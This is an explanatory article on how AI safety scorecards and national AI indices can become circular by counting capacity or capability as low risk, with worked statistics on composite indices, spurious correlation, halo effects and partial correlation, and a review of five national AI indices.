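# Circularity in AI safety scorecards: when capacity is counted as low risk

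## What do AI safety scorecards measure, and where can they become circular?

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating of companies, countries or AI models on safety, responsibility or readiness. Governments, buyers and journalists use these ratings because few of them can inspect an AI developer or a foreign regulator themselves. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, many states have made rising in the rankings a policy goal. Scorecard makers often award points for resources such as money, research staff, laws and published documents, or for a model's general ability. Readers may then take a high score as a sign of low risk, which assumes that resources or ability make AI safer. The argument becomes circular when somebody later cites the same scores as evidence for that assumption.

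Scorecards come in three kinds: company grades, national indices and model benchmarks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts grade the safety practices of nine leading AI companies. Among national indices, Puerta Pereira explains in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* that the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, is meant to measure how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Model benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions. Testers who use HarmBench, for instance, put harmful requests to a model and count the harmful answers.

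### Risk and capacity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The wording predates AI policy, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces nearly the same definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards.

How likely and how severe a harm is depends on the hazard, the exposure to it and any safeguards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to help somebody design a weapon. Exposure is how many people, systems or uses the hazard can reach. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based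 Systems* (2026) criticises this, since a severe hazard that reaches nobody may carry very little risk. Some frameworks add a further element. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), for example, includes vulnerability, meaning whatever makes the exposed people more susceptible to harm, such as poverty or lack of education.

Exposure is easy to forget because test scores don't include it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, proposes correcting for it by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%), but hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common in a collection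 of real conversations. After the correction, the rate of harmful requests it fails to refuse is roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

Capacity is the money, staff, institutions, infrastructure and rules that a company or country can draw on. (Capability is what an AI model can do, as measured by general tests of ability.) *Capacity* (2017), from the United Nations disaster risk office (UNDRR), defines capacity as the strengths and resources available "to manage and reduce disaster risks". Index makers can easily overlook that purpose when they count researchers or data centres, which can also serve other ends.

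Some risk indices are designed to give a country a lower risk score for having more capacity. INFORM, a country index for humanitarian organisations, multiplies three numbers (hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity) and takes the cube root. A country that scores 8, 4 and 8 out of 10 has a risk score of about 6.3, the cube root of 256. If better institutions and emergency services bring the last number down to 2, the risk score falls to 4.0, although every hazard is as strong as before. This is a sensible model for cyclones, because a country's institutions don't affect how strong the storms are.

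AI developers are different because the same engineers, computers and money that go into safeguards also produce the hazard. Yu and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but people may judge it less safe because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. A developer with stronger safeguards can also let through more dangerous requests. Suppose a large developer receives a million dangerous requests a month and stops 99% of them, while a small one receives 10,000 and stops half. The large developer lets 10,000 through and the small one 5,000, and the large developer's more capable model probably gives more useful answers to each.

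Capacity can reduce risk, since money pays for security teams and testing, and most people would rather a powerful model be held by a developer that can afford both. But the effect depends on how the developer uses its resources, and counting them doesn't measure that.

Readiness indexes, which rate how prepared countries are to adopt or govern AI, have a similar ambiguity. Puerta Pereira lists the adoption of AI and other key technologies among the indicators in the 2024 Oxford Insights index, and wide adoption may well show that a country is ready. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines exposure to AI as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". By that definition, wide adoption also raises a country's exposure, so the same statistic can raise its readiness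 score and add to its risk.

### How a composite index works

National ratings are usually composite indices, which are single scores made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators, or measured items. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. Only a few steps involve arithmetic. A made-up index of "AI safety" for two countries, A and B, can illustrate that arithmetic.

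The makers begin by choosing indicators. Here they take the number of AI researchers, a cybersecurity rating and the number of serious AI incidents. The units differ, so the makers rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 100. A common method, min-max rescaling, uses the lowest and highest values found among all the countries in the index:

rescaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

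Where a larger number is worse, as with incidents, they subtract the result from 100.

| Indicator | Lowest and highest | Country A | Country B | A rescaled | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers per million people | 0 and 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 90 | 30 |
| Cybersecurity rating | 10 and 50 | 42 | 26 | 80 | 40 |
| Serious AI incidents per 10 million people | 0 and 50 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 90 |

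The scorecard's makers then weight the indicators and average them. With equal weights, A scores (90 + 80 + 20) ÷ 3 = 63.3 and B scores (30 + 40 + 90) ÷ 3 = 53.3. Country A leads the "AI safety" table by ten points despite having eight times as many serious incidents per person. If the makers instead give incidents half the weight and the other two indicators a quarter each, B leads with 62.5 to A's 52.5.

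Most composite indices use equal weights, which the OECD handbook cautions can hide a lack of evidence for that choice. Weights are value judgements whichever method produces them. The handbook also notes that in an ordinary average a surplus on one indicator makes up for a deficit on another, as A's score for researchers makes up for its score for incidents. A geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three values multiplied together, allows less of this when scores are low. It gives A 52.4 and B 47.6, so A still leads, but by about half as much.

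Rich countries tend to have both more researchers and better cybersecurity, because both cost money. National wealth is then a common factor, something that moves many indicators together. If two indicators largely measure the same underlying thing, that thing gets the weight of both, so wealth might account for most of two-thirds of the made-up index without being one of its indicators. This doesn't mean index makers should drop every indicator that moves with another. The handbook mentions an e-business index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and it leaves open whether to treat them as one fact or two.

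It takes a firmer position against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of how well a country innovates should count new products and leave out research spending, unless it expresses the products per unit of spending. By the same reasoning, an index of how safe a country's AI is would count incidents and leave out the number of researchers, provided all countries recorded incidents equally well.

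### Correlation and validity

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two quantities move together. The ordinary (Pearson) version measures how closely the points on a graph lie to a straight line. A value of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means there is no straight-line pattern. Rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order of the numbers. If five countries spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 million dollars on AI oversight and score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on some index, the rank correlation is 1, because more spending always goes with a higher score. The ordinary correlation is only about 0.72, because the last country's spending lies so far from the line. Rank correlation suits league tables, and one extreme value affects it less.

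The OECD handbook compares the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure of countries' technological capacity, with income per head in OECD countries. It reports a squared correlation (r²) of 0.47, or a correlation of about 0.69. Technology may make countries rich, or rich countries may buy more technology, and the handbook says the correlation cannot show which.

Correlations are nevertheless the usual way to check whether a score measures what it is named for. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same concept agree. For example, two tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests should rank models in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not simply track a different concept. If both refusal tests also rank the models in the same order as a general exam in mathematics and science, they may be measuring ability instead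 of refusal.

Shared inputs can make two scores falsely appear to have convergent validity. A shared input is an indicator or data source used in both of the scores being compared. Shared inputs are common because indices borrow data. For example, Chatham House found that seven of the ten indicators in an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index came directly from other indices. When two indices use the same outside ratings, they agree partly because they contain the same data.

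If a safety index closely tracks national wealth, it may measure only wealth, or rich countries may really suffer less harm from AI. The correlation alone therefore cannot establish that the index lacks discriminant validity. Telling the two explanations apart requires a held-out outcome, meaning harm or harmful behaviour that occurred and was not used to build the score.

### A small case of circularity

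Circularity occurs when a safety score includes capacity or capability, and someone then cites the score as evidence that capacity or capability brings safety. One shared cybersecurity rating is enough to cause this. Suppose a hypothetical country has a rating of 40 out of 100. One organisation averages the rating with a broadband score of 60 and publishes a readiness score of 50. Another subtracts the rating from 100 to get 60, averages that with a hazard score of 50, and publishes a risk score of 55.

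The country then adopts a national cybersecurity strategy, and the agency that issues the rating raises it to 80. Readiness rises to 70 and risk falls to 35, although broadband and the hazard haven't changed and nobody has yet checked whether the strategy prevented any attacks. Across many countries, a shared input like this tends to push the two scores in opposite directions. An analyst who plots one against the other may then report that readiness reduces AI risk, even though that relationship is partly built into the formulas.

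Each organisation may have had good reason to include the rating. Puerta Pereira lists cybersecurity among the readiness indicators of Oxford Insights, where it belongs, and Bengio and colleagues name poor cybersecurity as a risk factor because it could make an AI system easier to steal and misuse. The mistake is to treat the two scores as independent evidence. The OECD handbook describes the same problem in indices of sustainable development, most of which contain some measure of GDP, and advises analysts to take GDP out before they correlate such an index with GDP. This removes the shared input but not any common factor, since the remaining indicators may follow national wealth just as closely.

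### "Well prepared", "good practice" and "low risk"

Much of the confusion over scorecards comes from conflating three claims about a company or country: that it is well prepared, that it follows good practice, and that it is at low risk.

Preparedness means capacity, so a readiness index can properly count laws and computers if it is presented only as a measure of preparedness. Chatham House, however, considers "readiness" an ambiguous concept that different indices measure with inconsistent proxies. The older Oxford Insights index gave the existence of a national AI strategy as much weight as the national rate of internet use.

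The Future of Life Institute's grades are claims about good practice, meaning how a company conducts itself. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that they do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Reading them as if they did is like confusing a risk management framework, the continuing process by which an organisation finds and handles its risks, with a risk assessment, which evaluates the risks of a particular system. A company can run an excellent process and still find that its risks are large.

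A claim of low risk needs evidence of how likely and how severe the harm is, and it should specify who would be harmed. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* typically rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. The study attributes those ratings to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation, which are not the harms that users bear. A developer could be safe from all of these while its customers remained at risk of other harms. Model benchmarks come closer to measuring risk because testers observe what a model does, but only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between more and less severe harm.

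A country's capacity to govern AI can be a poor guide to the risk it faces. A country may have a well-funded AI regulator that never inspects anyone. Another may have no AI law, no regulator and hardly any AI in use, and for now face less risk than countries far above it in the readiness tables.

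## Why can high capacity and low reported risk go together when nothing was made safer?

If an analyst finds that countries with high readiness scores tend to have low AI risk scores, the reason may be that capacity protects people. But the same pattern appears when the two scores share inputs, when the risk formula subtracts capacity, when a common factor such as national wealth affects every indicator, or when raters let their overall impression of a country influence every grade. Several of these can operate at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

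### Shared inputs

The statistician Karl Pearson described the basic problem in 1897, in a paper on organ measurements, which anatomists often expressed as ratios. He showed that if x, y and z are unrelated and vary equally in proportion to their averages, the ratios x/z and y/z still correlate at about 0.5 (Tu, 2016, *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*).

Udny Yule's textbook *An introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with bones. Somebody measures three bones in each of many skeletons, then groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the bones in a group no longer come from the same skeleton. Dividing the first and second measurements in each group by the third gives two ratios. An unusually long third bone lowers both ratios, and an unusually short one raises both. About half of the variation in each ratio comes from its own bone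 and half from the shared bone, so the correlation between the ratios is about 0.5.

Pearson called this "spurious correlation". According to Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, he found it in data on how observers' measurements differ, and took some time to realise that it "had nothing to do with the manner of judging".

Per-person statistics have the same structure. An index might list AI researchers per million people beside AI incidents per million people. Even if the raw counts were unrelated to population and to each other, dividing both by population would make the two figures rise and fall together. This would make it harder to find that researchers prevent incidents.

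Scorecards more often share whole indicators, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose two organisations each average k indicators, and m of these appear in both scores. Both organisations standardise their indicators, which means rescaling each one to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any two different indicators correlate at p. (Real indicators correlate to differing degrees, so p stands for a typical value.)

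To find how far the scores vary together, pair every indicator in the first score with every indicator in the second. That makes k² pairs. In m of them an indicator meets itself and contributes 1, while each of the other k² − m pairs contributes p. To find how much one score varies by itself, pair its indicators with one another in the same way. An indicator meets itself k times, and the remaining k(k − 1) pairs contribute p each. Dividing the first total by the second gives the correlation between the two scores:

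correlation = (m + (k² − m)p) ÷ (k + k(k − 1)p)

If one organisation turns its score into a risk score by subtracting it from 100, the correlation stays the same size and becomes negative. For two scores with ten indicators each, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between different indicators (p) | No shared indicators | Three shared indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
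| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

If two scores each use ten indicators and share three of them, their correlation is exactly 0.30 when the indicators are otherwise unrelated. With 50 countries, that correlation would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and an analyst could report that better-prepared countries face less risk.

Overlaps can be hard to spot because indices often contain other indices. INFORM, the humanitarian risk index, includes four others, among them the Human Development Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) generally discourage this practice in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. Developers who borrow an index don't control what goes into it, and some of its components may duplicate indicators they have already included.

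### Common factors

Removing shared indicators solves the problem only if the remaining indicators are unrelated. When different indicators correlate at 0.5, two ten-indicator scores correlate at 0.91 even if they have no indicators in common. If the scores shared three indicators, replacing those three in one score with new ones would lower the correlation from 0.94 to 0.91. Dropping them from both scores and averaging the remaining seven in each would lower it only to 0.88.

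When single indicators have a correlation of 0.5, scores that average ten of them have a correlation of 0.91, because averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each indicator. Suppose national wealth is the only thing the indicators have in common, and it explains half of the variation in each. One country may have more researchers than its wealth would suggest and another may have faster broadband, but over ten indicators these differences largely offset one another. Wealth then explains 91% of the variation in the average. Among AI models, general ability can be the common factor, as wealth is among countries.

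Good practice in building indices makes it more likely that high capacity and low reported risk will go together even when nothing was made safer. Auditors at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefer the indicators in an index to correlate with one another at between 0.30 and 0.95, because an average of unrelated items summarises none of them well. But if every pair of indicators correlates at 0.30, the bottom of that range, both within and between two indices, then two ten-indicator scores with no indicators in common will correlate at 0.81.

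INFORM shows how strong a common factor can be in real data. Its makers treat vulnerability (poverty, inequality, displaced people) and lack of coping capacity (weak institutions and infrastructure) as separate parts of risk. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that the two correlate at 0.77 across 191 countries. The socio-economic half of vulnerability correlates more closely with lack of coping capacity (0.90) than with vulnerability as a whole (0.81). Some of this correlation may come from overlapping indicators, but poor countries also tend to have poor households, few doctors and bad roads at the same time.

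### Risk formulas that contain capacity

An organisation could define risk as hazard minus capacity. If hazard and capacity are unrelated and vary equally, half of the variation in the risk score comes from capacity. The score then correlates with capacity at −0.71 (−1/√2), even if both are random numbers.

Medical researchers call this problem mathematical coupling, which Tu defines as correlating two variables when one contains all or part of the other. It has caused a long dispute about recovery from stroke. Researchers measure recovery as a patient's later score minus the first one, then ask whether recovery depends on the first score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* recounts that some critics consider the pattern spurious, because even when the two scores are unrelated, the first score and recovery have a correlation of about −0.71.

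Subtracting capacity from hazard can hide a hazard that grows with capacity. Suppose the two correlate at +0.5, as they might among AI developers whose engineers build both the dangerous model and its safeguards. The risk score still correlates with capacity at −0.5. The formula subtracts a point of hazard for each point of capacity, and a correlation between the score and capacity cannot show whether capacity actually offsets hazard at that rate.

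Tu gives an example from dentistry in which ignoring the coupling reversed the conclusion. Surgeons treated 47 gum lesions and measured the depth of the pocket around the tooth before and after. The percentage reduction correlated with the original depth at 0.35, which seemed to show that deeper pockets healed better. But the percentage reduction is itself calculated from the original depth. Tu calculated that the correlation would have been about 0.63 if surgery had shrunk every pocket by the same percentage on average. Since 0.35 is well below that, the deeper pockets had healed proportionally less. With a coupled score, an analyst has to compare the observed correlation with the one the formula would produce by itself, rather than with zero.

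INFORM multiplies its three parts (hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity), so risk is zero if any part is zero. In an example from INFORM's makers, a country has no tropical cyclone risk if cyclones never occur, nobody lives in their path, every household has enough wealth and good enough housing to withstand them, or the country can cope and recover perfectly. A humanitarian agency deciding where its help will be needed would be wrong to leave out coping capacity.

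However, the resulting score cannot show that capacity works. If the three parts were unrelated and varied equally in percentage terms, each would correlate with the risk score at about 0.58 (1 divided by the square root of 3). Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that lack of coping capacity correlates with the risk score at 0.82. The correlation is higher because countries that lack capacity also tend to have more vulnerable people and more conflict. The 0.82 therefore reflects INFORM's formula and the correlations among its parts. It is not evidence that strong institutions prevent disasters, because the comparison doesn't include disaster deaths.

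A country's number of internet users, one of the indicators of coping capacity, correlates with its INFORM risk score at 0.78 (fewer users, higher risk). The share of its people exposed to earthquakes correlates with the score at only 0.05, so a low score is poor evidence that a country has few earthquakes. The auditors judge the index adequate on the whole, and they explain the weak correlations for natural hazards partly by geography, since places that have cyclones seldom have droughts.

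In INFORM, lack of coping capacity correlates at only 0.15 with natural hazards and at 0.53 with human hazard, which means violent conflict. Natural hazards depend little on institutions, but weak states may be more prone to war, or war may weaken states. AI resembles conflict more than earthquakes because the capacity of companies and governments affects the size of the hazard.

An analyst can measure how much a formula contributes to a correlation by scrambling the data. Pearson proposed this as a thought experiment, and Frets later did it with real measurements. Anthropologists had noticed that people with longer heads had a lower head index, which is the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. Some attributed this to compensating growth, in which a head that grows long stays narrow. Among more than a thousand men, Frets found a correlation of −0.43 between length and index.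 He then listed the breadths in reverse order, which paired each man's length with another man's breadth, and recalculated the index. The correlation became −0.70. For women it went from −0.51 to −0.65. Because the arithmetic alone produced a stronger negative correlation than real heads did, compensating growth wasn't needed to explain it. If anything, longer heads tended to be slightly broader.

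The same test would work for an AI risk index. An analyst would give each country another country's capacity score, recompute the risk scores, and correlate them with the reassigned scores. Any remaining correlation would come from the formula, since the reassigned scores carry no information about the countries that receive them.

### Overall impressions

Many scorecards use people's judgements as well as counts. A judge who thinks well of a country or company may give it good marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, reports Edward Thorndike's figures for 137 aviation cadets. One judge's ratings of their intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with his ratings of their leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, the correlation between general ability as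 an officer and flying ability averaged 0.67. Some of these qualities may be related, but the true correlation between intelligence and physique is probably lower than 0.51.

A halo affects scores in the same way as a real common factor, but it exists only in the raters' minds. Suppose a rater's general impression varies as much from country to country as the quality being graded. Two grades for unrelated qualities will then correlate at 0.5. If the same raters supply ten grades for a readiness index and ten different grades for a safety index, the indices will correlate at 0.91, as in the table above. The two indices share no indicators, so this correlation can't be reduced by removing shared ones.

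Researchers have argued over how large this effect is in ratings of governments. The World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, one of INFORM's measures of coping capacity, combines surveys with ratings by experts and organisations. The political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank found that countries whose economies had grown quickly in the previous two years received better ratings. They took this as a sign that raters were judging the economy instead of the government.

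Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), who make the indicator, replied in *Growth and Governance*. They first repeated the analysis for all six of their governance indicators in seven years, and recent growth went with better ratings in 32 of the 42 cases. They then entered income as a logarithm, which is standard practice, and changed the measure of education so that they could include about 150 countries instead of about 100. After these changes, recent growth went with better ratings in only 6 cases and with worse ratings in 7.

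Kaufmann and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in a measure of how professional a country's civil service is, which involved no general impressions. Their critics had praised this measure and considered it free of such bias. It covered only 35 countries, but those that had grown quickly over 20 years again scored higher, so the link between good government and long-run growth doesn't come only from flattering ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues also calculated that, even by their critics' own method, a halo from recent growth would explain only 1.6% to 5.6% of the differences between countries in Government Effectiveness.

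That is good evidence against a large halo from recent growth, but weaker evidence against a halo from wealth. Both sides' analyses held income constant before looking at growth, so raters who always think well of rich countries would not have shown up in those percentages.

Ordinary people's opinions of government follow the economy. Besley, Dann and Dray, in *Growth experiences and trust in government*, combined surveys of 3.3 million people in 166 countries. People who had lived through faster growth trusted their governments more and rated their performance higher. Their trust in other people did not rise in the same way, which suggests growth doesn't simply make respondents more positive about everything. Their higher opinion of government may also be accurate, since a government that presides over growth may be doing its job well.

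### Adjusting for capacity

Comparing countries with the same capacity can help show whether capacity explains why a safety score predicts an outcome. There are rarely enough such countries to compare directly, so analysts use partial correlation, which estimates how the score and the outcome would correlate if capacity stayed constant.

Suppose a safety score correlates with an outcome at 0.50. The outcome might be freedom from serious AI incidents, so that a higher number is better. The score correlates with capacity at 0.90, and the outcome correlates with capacity at 0.50. If the score had no connection with the outcome except through capacity, the two would correlate at 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The actual figure is only 0.05 higher. Partial correlation divides this excess by a measure of how much variation in the score and the outcome capacity leaves unexplained:

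adjusted correlation = (0.50 − 0.90 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.05 ÷ 0.377 ≈ 0.13

Before the adjustment, the safety score seemed to explain a quarter of the variation in the outcome (0.50 squared). Among countries of equal capacity, it explains less than 2% of the remaining variation. Even with data from 190 countries, an adjusted correlation of 0.13 would be too small to distinguish from zero. Capacity also predicts the outcome just as well as the score does, and somebody who already knew a country's capacity would learn little more about the outcome from its score.

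Such an adjustment is only as good as the measure of capacity. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools rose with the temperature. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and adjusting for the actual temperature reduced this to −0.02. But when they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, a correlation of 0.33 remained, which would wrongly suggest that ice cream is linked to drowning for some reason other than heat.

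The same thing can happen to the safety score. Suppose it consists of capacity and random error alone, and correlates with the outcome at 0.45 only because capacity does. With a perfect measure of capacity, the adjusted correlation is zero. If 40% of the variation in the capacity measure is error, the adjusted correlation is 0.27, twice the figure in the worked case above. An analyst could easily publish that as evidence that the score measures safety "over and above" capacity. Analysts are especially prone to this mistake when they use national income per head to measure capacity, because statisticians measure income fairly well but it is only a rough stand-in for a country's capacity to govern AI.

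More data makes this worse, since a large sample can detect the leftover correlation more reliably. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often an analyst would find a separate effect when none exists, an error the usual test is supposed to limit to 5%. With fairly good measures, in which error makes up only 20% of the variation, the rate was 9% in one case with 300 observations and 25% in another with 30,000, although the underlying correlations in the larger case were only half as strong. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly account for measurement error.

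Adjusting for capacity can also remove a real effect. Suppose a safety law leads a government to hire inspectors, and the inspectors prevent accidents. If the measure of capacity includes inspectors, comparing countries of equal capacity means comparing countries with equal numbers of inspectors. The law will then seem useless, although it is the reason the inspectors are there. Before adjusting, an analyst therefore needs information beyond the correlations to decide whether capacity came before what the score measures or resulted from it.

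### When capacity does protect people

There is a strong case in principle that capacity provides real protection. With enough resources, security staff can make a dangerous model harder to steal, testers can find faults before release, and a regulator's engineers can tell whether a company has fixed them. Evidence from disasters offers some support. According to INFORM, deaths, injuries and homelessness fall mostly on developing countries, while economic costs fall mainly on industrialised ones. Richer countries have better warnings and sturdier buildings, but also more property to lose, so whether they appear safer depends on which harm the analyst counts.

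Wealth may raise a country's readiness score and separately pay for the things that keep people safe. The score would then predict harm fairly well, but a government that raised it by publishing a strategy document would protect nobody. The direction of cause and effect may also be disputed, and a correlation at a single date is consistent with either direction. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which good institutions led to long-run economic growth, while Kurtz and Schrank conclude that growth improves government more than the reverse.

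Different tests can separate the explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Rebuild both scores without the indicators they share | The correlation shrinks or disappears |
| Capacity in the risk formula | Scramble capacity among countries and recompute risk | Much of the correlation survives |
| Common factor | Follow countries whose capacity rose without any change in wealth | Harm stays the same |
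| Overall impression | Have raters grade evidence without knowing whose it is | Grades for different qualities agree less |
| Real protection | Raise capacity in some places, chosen at random, and not in others | Harm falls where capacity rose |

The tests for real protection and for a common factor both need a held-out outcome. An analyst can rebuild or scramble published scores in an afternoon, but following countries over time takes years, and their wealth usually changes while their capacity does.

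A randomized trial would give the clearest answer. A funder could draw lots among 40 regional agencies that oversee AI in hospitals and pay for extra inspectors at 20 of them. Their readiness scores would rise at once, because the number of inspectors is one of the indicators. If serious errors fell from 10 to 6 per 100,000 patients in the funded regions over two years and stayed at 10 in the others, wealth would be unlikely to explain the difference, because the regions were chosen by lot. Neither a formula nor a rater's opinion could change how many patients were harmed. Independent reviewers would have to count errors the same way in every region, because if the new inspectors did the counting, they might record more errors simply because they were looking for them.

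It would also help to track a harm that the inspectors could not affect, such as surgical infections in operations that involved no AI. If those infections fell just as much in the funded regions, something other than AI inspection was probably making hospitals safer.

Governments seldom assign capacity at random, so researchers more often have to wait for an event that tests many countries at about the same time, as COVID-19 did for the countries scored by an index of pandemic preparedness.

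## Which national AI indices count capacity as safety?

Of five recent national AI indices, the Global Index for AI Safety counts capacity as safety most directly. It gives countries credit for safety papers, patents and institutes, and then reports that developed countries are better prepared. Of the other four, two cover countries' readiness to use AI and two cover how countries govern it. These four also reward capacity, but this misleads only readers who take the scores as a measure of risk.

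| Index | What its makers set out to measure | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 (Oxford Insights) | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | Policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion of AI, resilience |
| AI Preparedness Index (International Monetary Fund) | Preparedness to adopt AI | Digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, economic integration, regulation |
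| AGILE Index 2025 (Chinese research institutes) | Whether governance keeps pace with AI development | AI development, governance environment, governance instruments, governance effectiveness |
| Global Index for AI Safety 2025 (a group of the same institutes) | Readiness for AI safety challenges | Cybersecurity, few incidents, safety institutes, laws, papers and patents, international participation, plans for existential risks |
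| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 (Global Center on AI Governance) | Whether countries have the conditions for responsible AI | AI policy, civil society engagement, enabling conditions such as the rule of law |

### Readiness to use AI

In 2025 Oxford Insights widened the question behind its index beyond the use of AI in public services. In the new edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) ask "to what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They rate 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

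Resilience, the pillar closest to safety, covers how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental problems of widespread AI use, including whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to national security. Computing power and a mature AI industry earn points in other pillars, so a country could raise its total score by building data centres without preparing any better for the risks they bring.

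Readers can also draw circular conclusions from such an index. The first takeaway in *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, is that "governance matters more than technology alone". Two of the index's six pillars, policy capacity and governance, award points for governance, so countries with high scores would tend to be well governed on paper even if governance made no difference to how well AI served the public.

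According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the International Monetary Fund's index concerns preparedness for AI adoption. A country with fast networks, skilled workers and suitable regulation is prepared in that sense, but its exposure will probably grow as it adopts more AI.

### Sources that appear in several indices

The methodologies of the other three indices confirm seven sources that appear in more than one of them:

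| Source | AGILE Index | Global Index for AI Safety | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Cybersecurity Index (ITU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators (World Bank) | Yes | No | Yes, for the rule of law |
| GovTech data on digital government (World Bank) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Incidents Monitor (OECD) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DBLP, a database of computer science papers | Yes | Yes | No |
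| Patent records (World Intellectual Property Organization) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Participation in AI summits and declarations | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the cybersecurity index from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU) is in all three. Its weight is just 1.2% in the Global Index on Responsible AI and roughly 0.8% in the AGILE Index, where it is one of five sources for one of three indicators in one of two dimensions of one of four pillars. In the Global Index for AI Safety, it makes up half of one of the six pillars, or about 8% of the total if the pillars count equally.

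The Global Index on Responsible AI shares three sources with AGILE, but they make up only 6.2% of its score before penalties, which is too little to cause much correlation between the two indices. AGILE overlaps more with the Global Index for AI Safety because largely the same people built both, so agreement between those two about a country does not confirm either result.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

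For this index, researchers in 135 countries looked for laws, strategies, government projects and civil society activity. Adeleke and colleagues combine 37 indicators in five equally weighted dimensions, such as "labour and skills" and "trust and safety". In each dimension AI policy counts for 60%, civil society engagement for 10% and enabling conditions for 30%:

raw score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

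Norway comes first. Its scores of 71.2 for policy, 42.9 for civil society and 94.1 for enabling conditions give it a total of 75.3.

The enabling conditions are 15 indicators taken from other organisations' data. They include the ITU's cybersecurity index, World Bank measures of the rule of law and digital public services, the Global Peace Index, and whether the poorest 40% of people can afford a mobile device. Hardly any concern AI specifically. They are reasonable to include, because a right to challenge an AI decision is of little use in a country without working courts. But they give a country points before its government has done anything about AI.

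Kosovo, an extreme case, scored zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall, ahead of 32 countries. Nearly all of its score came from enabling conditions (60.9 × 0.3 = 18.3), although seven of the 15 indicators in that category had no data for Kosovo. Where Adeleke and colleagues couldn't use an earlier figure from the same source, they generally filled gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This is a standard way to handle missing data, but it ties a country's scores to national income even on indicators for which it has no data.

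The "trust and safety" dimension also mixes capacity with safety. One of its indicators gives top marks to countries with a working system for exchanging data across all sectors, open to companies and civil society as well as public bodies. Such a system can improve services, but it can also let a mistake or an intrusion reach more people's records.

AI policy has twice the weight of enabling conditions, and most of its points depend on documents. For each of 17 policy indicators, a country can earn up to 16 points for its frameworks, such as laws, strategies and guidelines, and up to 6 for government initiatives. Up to 12 of the 16 depend on the type of document. A guideline gets 7, while provisions for carrying out a framework, such as a responsible body or a budget, are worth at most 1.

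Each initiative earns two points, up to a limit of three initiatives. The formula only counts them, so a training workshop earns as much as an independent oversight body. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found that 70 countries used training courses and workshops to put their frameworks into practice, but only 28 used independent oversight bodies.

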